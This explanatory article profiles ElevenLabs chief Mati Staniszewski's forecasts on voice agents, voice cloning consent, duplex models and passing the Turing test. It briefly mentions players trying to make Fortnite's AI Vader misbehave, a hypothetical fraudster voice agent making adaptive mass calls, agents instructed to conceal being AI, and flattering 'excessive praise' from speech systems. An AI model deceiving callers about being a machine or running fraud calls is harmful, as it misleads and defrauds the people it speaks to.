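Actors and customers also need a way to tell whether a clone already in circulation has the original speaker's permission. In September 2025, ElevenLabs announced a partnership with the Association for the Independent Labeling of AI Speech (AILAS), a Japanese non-profit. AILAS issues an ID confirming that the speaker knew about the clone and agreed to specific terms. The ID appears beside the voice in ElevenLabs' library and links to a registry that lists any exclusions, such as commercial use.

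Staniszewski called the outside registry "a step toward making AI voice adoption easier" while protecting actors' rights. It is better than relying on the company's word alone, especially after the narrators' lawsuit. It works best for studios that want to behave properly and need to know which voices are safe to use.

More than 3,700 Japanese professionals were eligible for the scheme, and ElevenLabs (2025) projected that up to 20% of them, or about 740 people, would register in the first year.

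### Darth Vader and the actors who imitated him

Other actors may be worse off even when the owner of a famous voice consents to its use. In May 2025 the video game Fortnite introduced a Darth Vader who could talk with players in an AI version of James Earl Jones's voice. Staniszewski told Sequoia Capital that ElevenLabs had worked with the game's maker, Epic Games, to recreate the voice. Jones had agreed before his death to let another voice company, Respeecher, use his archived recordings, and his family supported the Fortnite version, according to Carcasole's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*.

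The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA nevertheless filed an unfair labour practice charge on 19 May, not against ElevenLabs but against Llama Productions, an Epic subsidiary that had a contract with the union. In its statement, SAG-AFTRA welcomed the right of members and their estates to control digital replicas, but objected that Llama had replaced human performers without giving notice or bargaining over terms. It mentioned in particular the actors who had previously matched Vader's "iconic rhythm and tone" in video games.

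The union was defending actors whose job was to sound like somebody else. They owned no rights in Jones's voice, so a licence from his estate gave them nothing, and their only leverage was collective bargaining. Under Staniszewski's model, the person whose voice the software copies is paid.

The union reportedly withdrew the charge by the end of July 2025, shortly after its members ratified a new video game contract. Gaming Amigos' *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice* based this on posts on X and noted that neither side had confirmed the withdrawal.

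In April 2026 Epic announced a feature that lets people who build their own Fortnite worlds add talking characters with ElevenLabs voices. For a minor character, who has no famous voice to license, the developer can choose a cloned voice from a library. The actor whose voice was cloned may earn a little each time the character speaks, but an actor who might have auditioned for the part earns nothing.

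## His forecasts for voice agents and talking to software

Video game characters normally speak lines an actor has recorded, but Fortnite's Darth Vader generated answers as players talked to him. Staniszewski told Pillay that this was probably one of ElevenLabs' biggest deployments ever, with millions of players. Some tried to make Vader say things he shouldn't. Staniszewski told Sequoia Capital that the product was "holding up", though as a supplier he was judging his own work. Nobody can check everything a voice agent will say before its release, as a producer can with a dubbed film.

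### From dubbing to agents

In July 2024 Staniszewski said that conversational AI could become the biggest use of voice technology in the coming years. A year later he told Sequoia Capital that "everybody is building an agent". Customers had been building agents around ElevenLabs' voices, so the company started selling the complete system. In April 2026 he called getting agents into businesses the company's "biggest focus" in *The world of voice AI, with Mati Staniszewski of ElevenLabs* (2026), an episode of Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe.

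By September 2026, ElevenLabs counted 10 million agents launched, up from 2 million about a year earlier. Those 2 million had handled 33 million conversations by that point in 2025, an average of about 16 each. Presumably many were abandoned experiments, while a few busy phone lines took most of the calls. The 2026 announcement doesn't include the number of conversations, so it is little evidence of how much people use the agents.

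Some deployments are large. According to the research firm Sacra, the bank Revolut introduced ElevenLabs agents in January 2026 to support more than 4 million customers. A month later the payments company Klarna made an ElevenLabs agent the first point of contact for phone support in the United States, where it has 35 million customers. Sacra estimates that ElevenLabs' annualised revenue reached $700 million in November, more than double its estimate for the end of 2025. ElevenLabs credited voice agents for its growth in the first four months of the year. None of these figures separates agents from other products, but Staniszewski's 2024 remark looks like a good commercial forecast.

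### Why he expects people to talk to software

Staniszewski argues that speech carries emotion, intonation and imperfections that text loses, and that people respond to those cues. He also has some evidence from his own sales department. About 30% of visitors who fill in ElevenLabs' contact form choose to finish by talking to an agent, according to Pigment's *Mati Staniszewski (ElevenLabs): Why your voice will be the new AI interface*, an undated interview from after the Iconic Marketplace opened. He told Collison that these people describe their plans more fully than they would in writing, but they may also be the keenest customers, who would have written more anyway.

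This is a better argument for speaking to software than for listening to it. People can skim a page of flight times much faster than an agent can read it aloud. Staniszewski conceded part of this when he told Pigment that voice would "not be the only pillar", because learning also needs pictures and robots need to see what is around them. He thought the main change was three to five years away, and that robots would take longer, probably decades.

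Collison complained that he couldn't get his phone to read him a PDF while he was driving. Staniszewski mostly blamed companies for being slow to adopt the technology. He expected good voice models in internet-connected cars during 2026, and in cars without a connection two or three years later.

In 2025 he told Sequoia Capital that education would change first, and that within five to ten years most people would routinely learn with a voice agent. He hoped that chess players would soon have a grandmaster such as Magnus Carlsen talk them through a game. By the time of the Pigment interview, Chess.com already offered AI versions of Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, and MasterClass had an AI Gordon Ramsay that taught cooking. He offered no evidence on whether students learn more from these products, and a famous voice can make a wrong answer more convincing.

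Staniszewski thinks live translation is the most underrated of his forecasts, calling it "totally underhyped". He compared it to the Babel fish in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which translates any language for whoever puts it in their ear. A traveller could speak Polish and the listener would hear the local language in the traveller's own voice, with the same emotion. ElevenLabs has already done this with recordings, including the podcaster Lex Fridman's interview with Narendra Modi, which it produced in English and Hindi. Live speech is harder because the software has to start translating before it has heard the whole sentence, and in some languages the verb comes last. Staniszewski expected headphones to be among the first devices to do it, but said in 2025 that the right device did not exist yet.

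If Staniszewski is right about translation, many honest callers will use clones of their own voices. A classifier would correctly label their audio as AI-generated, but that label would no longer be a strong sign of deception.

His third forecast is that assistants will book restaurants, take notes in meetings and call customer support for their users. One existing example is the "Guinndex", for which a developer used ElevenLabs' technology to phone pubs across Ireland and ask the price of a pint of Guinness. Staniszewski said 3,000 places reported prices.

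### Cascaded and duplex designs

The agents that ElevenLabs had in production in 2025 were cascaded systems. Suppose a caller tells a bank, "I lost my card on, um, Tuesday." The system handles this in four steps:

1. A speech-to-text model transcribes the words.
2. A turn-taking model judges, from the silence and the wording, whether the caller has finished or is still trying to remember the day.
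3. A language model reads the transcript and writes a reply.
4. A text-to-speech model reads the reply aloud.

Each step can add delay, and a plain transcript doesn't show whether the caller sounded calm or frightened. ElevenLabs has since added an "expressive mode", in which the agent detects the caller's emotion and adjusts its words and tone.

A duplex design does all of this in one model that listens and speaks at the same time. It can react while the caller is still talking, and the caller's tone does not have to pass through text. Staniszewski told Sequoia Capital that a duplex model would always be quicker and a little more expressive, but less reliable. ElevenLabs was developing both designs, and he expected to release a duplex model "soon". In October 2025 he told Pillay about an internal prototype that combined a language model with speech, which he hoped to turn into the company's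 next big model later that year.

By April 2026 he mainly backed the cascaded design. He told Cheeky Pint that models that go straight from speech to speech were "definitely dumber" because they usually have to be small to answer quickly. Businesses also want to see what happened at each step. He thought speech-to-speech would suit AI companions, where speed matters more and invented answers matter less. Eventually, a system might use speech-to-speech for easy exchanges and switch to the cascade for hard ones.

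The benchmarks mostly support him on intelligence. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) compared voice agents with a text model on 278 tasks. GPT-5 completed 85% of them in text. The voice agents, all of which can listen and speak at once, completed 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% with noise and varied accents. A cascaded system would probably score below 85% too, since it can get a name or an account number wrong when transcribing speech for its language model.

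*DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, August 2026) tested five commercial speech-to-speech agents with simulated callers on telephone-quality audio. The top agent completed 49% of tasks, and the agents that were best at conversation were not the best at completing tasks.

That result fits what Staniszewski told Sequoia Capital, that the voice is "just the enabler". To help a customer, the bank's agent also needs the rules on lost cards and a way to freeze the account. He said that connecting an agent to phone networks, customer databases and call-centre software takes the most time, and that some companies' internal records are "pretty gnarly".

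The cascaded design makes this easier because a customer can choose the language model and fall back on another if the first fails. It also means ElevenLabs buys a central part of its product from possible rivals. Dina (2026), in *ElevenLabs' CEO on $600m revenue and the AI labs*, reported from the RAISE Summit in July that the company has to survive competition from firms "whose models it pays to use".

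### Did an agent pass for human by early 2026?

Staniszewski's most testable forecast concerns the Turing test, which measures whether people can tell a machine from a human in conversation. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports results from the strict version of the test, run by text. Each judge spent five minutes talking to a person and a program at the same time, then chose which one was human. Judges chose GPT-4.5, playing a humanlike persona, as the human 73% of the time.

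In an interview Sequoia Capital published on 1 July 2025, Staniszewski said he would love to prove that year that a voice agent could pass as human. He called the goal very ambitious and allowed himself until early 2026. He wanted most people to say afterwards that they had spoken to another human, though he expected unusually attentive listeners to be harder to convince. He did not say how long they would talk, what about, or whether anyone would warn them that the speaker might be an AI. He seems to have meant a test with an ordinary listener in an open-ended live conversation, which is easier to pass than one in which a suspicious judge compares the agent with a real person.

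In October he told Pillay that customer-support calls "probably" passed already, but that richer conversation still needed more emotional awareness and intelligence. The following April, he dropped the "probably" for support calls, but agreed with Collison that agents had not passed as true conversational partners. A fully interactive game character was much further off. He now hoped to pass in every setting "in the next year or so". By his own account, he missed the original date for general conversation, and the new one falls around spring 2027. In May, Sequoia Capital summarised one of his talks as explaining why emotional intelligence was still the next frontier in voice.

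His claim about support calls is plausible, but he gave no test results for it. These calls are short and predictable, and someone seeking a refund isn't listening for signs of a machine. Many callers might not notice an agent that they would easily identify if asked whether it was a machine.

In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) independently tested nine speech systems from other companies. They recorded 28 people talking to the systems and collected 2,968 judgements from 397 listeners by mid-September 2025. Listeners mistook the machines for humans 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system. They recognised real people in 87% of English dialogues and 70% of Chinese ones.

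Li and colleagues had made the test easier for the systems by evening out the pauses and discarding conversations in which a system revealed that it was a machine. On the other hand, the judges only listened to recordings, most of them under a minute long. The systems remembered what people had said and followed the logic almost as well as humans, but judges could recognize them by their regular rhythm, flat emotion and excessive praise. This supports what Staniszewski said about emotion in October more than what he said about intelligence. Listeners who knew AI well were also harder to fool, so the test may become harder to pass as more people use agents.

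That study ended before his deadline, and the later evidence is less direct. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), 80.5% of participants said they had realised within ten seconds that they were talking to an AI agent. But these were video agents, and the most common clue was unnatural movement, followed by the voice.

In *DuplexAct*, Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested conversational skills in 14 duplex models that October. The four commercial models always stopped when a user interrupted. They were much worse at starting on time, and began a proper reply within the required interval only 27.5% to 41.3% of the time. They almost never made the small noises, such as "mm-hm", that show someone is listening. Dong and colleagues scored the models automatically and did not test whether people mistook them for humans, but a human listener would probably notice these faults in a long conversation.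 ElevenLabs' software was good enough for the researchers to use it as the voice of many of the simulated users.

None of these studies tested an ElevenLabs agent, but nothing in them suggests that any company met his original deadline for open conversation.

### Fraud and agents that call other agents

The Biden robocall played everyone the same recording. A fraudster's voice agent could answer questions and try a different story if the first one failed. It could also make thousands of these calls at once, much as the Guinndex rang pubs.

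The safeguards Staniszewski describes are mostly moderation, including checks for calls that attempt fraud. He told Pigment that guardrails should be "the first thing" in a product, but the company did not put them first in its 2023 launch. He did not tell Pigment or Sequoia Capital how many agents the company had shut down.

His preference for cascaded systems may help detect misuse, though he presents it as a benefit to businesses. These systems write the agent's reply as text before speaking it, so a filter can check it first. A duplex model doesn't have to produce text before it speaks. But the text won't always reveal fraud, because a real bank and a fraudster may both ask a caller to confirm an account number. ElevenLabs also has to know whether the customer running the agent is really the bank.

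Staniszewski raised the problem of assistants that phone other companies' agents. "How do you know it's real or not?" he asked in 2025, without offering an answer. His idea of authenticating human callers doesn't cover this case, since there may be no human on the line. A restaurant hardly cares whether a caller is synthetic, as long as a real customer will turn up, but a bank needs proof that the account holder authorised this agent to make this payment. The agent's voice can't prove that, because another agent could clone it, but a signed digital permission could, and the two agents could exchange it as data instead of speech.

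### Sounding human while admitting to be a machine

Staniszewski told Pillay that he wanted people to "know that they are interacting with AI". In the same interview he called passing the Turing test the company's "North Star". These aims conflict if passing means that the listener wrongly believes the speaker is human. Li and colleagues had to instruct some of their systems not to reveal that they were AI, because a system that does so immediately fails the test.

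His best reply, though he has not put it quite this way, is that a conversation can feel natural without fooling anybody. An agent could say in its first sentence that it is an AI and then talk as well as a person. Visitors who speak with his sales agent, for example, choose to do so knowing it is an AI, and he says they tell it more than they would write on a form. Pigment adds that they may feel more comfortable with it at that stage than with a human salesperson.

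This works well when people choose to talk to an agent, but less well when the agent calls them. People may hang up on a machine, which gives a business a reason to delay the announcement or leave it out. ElevenLabs could prevent this by building in an announcement that its customers can't switch off.

Staniszewski would also have to give up part of his July 2025 goal, that listeners would say they had spoken to another human. The goal he described to Pillay, that it feels "like a real conversation", is easier to reconcile with honesty. ElevenLabs could test that version by telling callers at the start that they are speaking to a machine and asking at the end whether they would have preferred a person.
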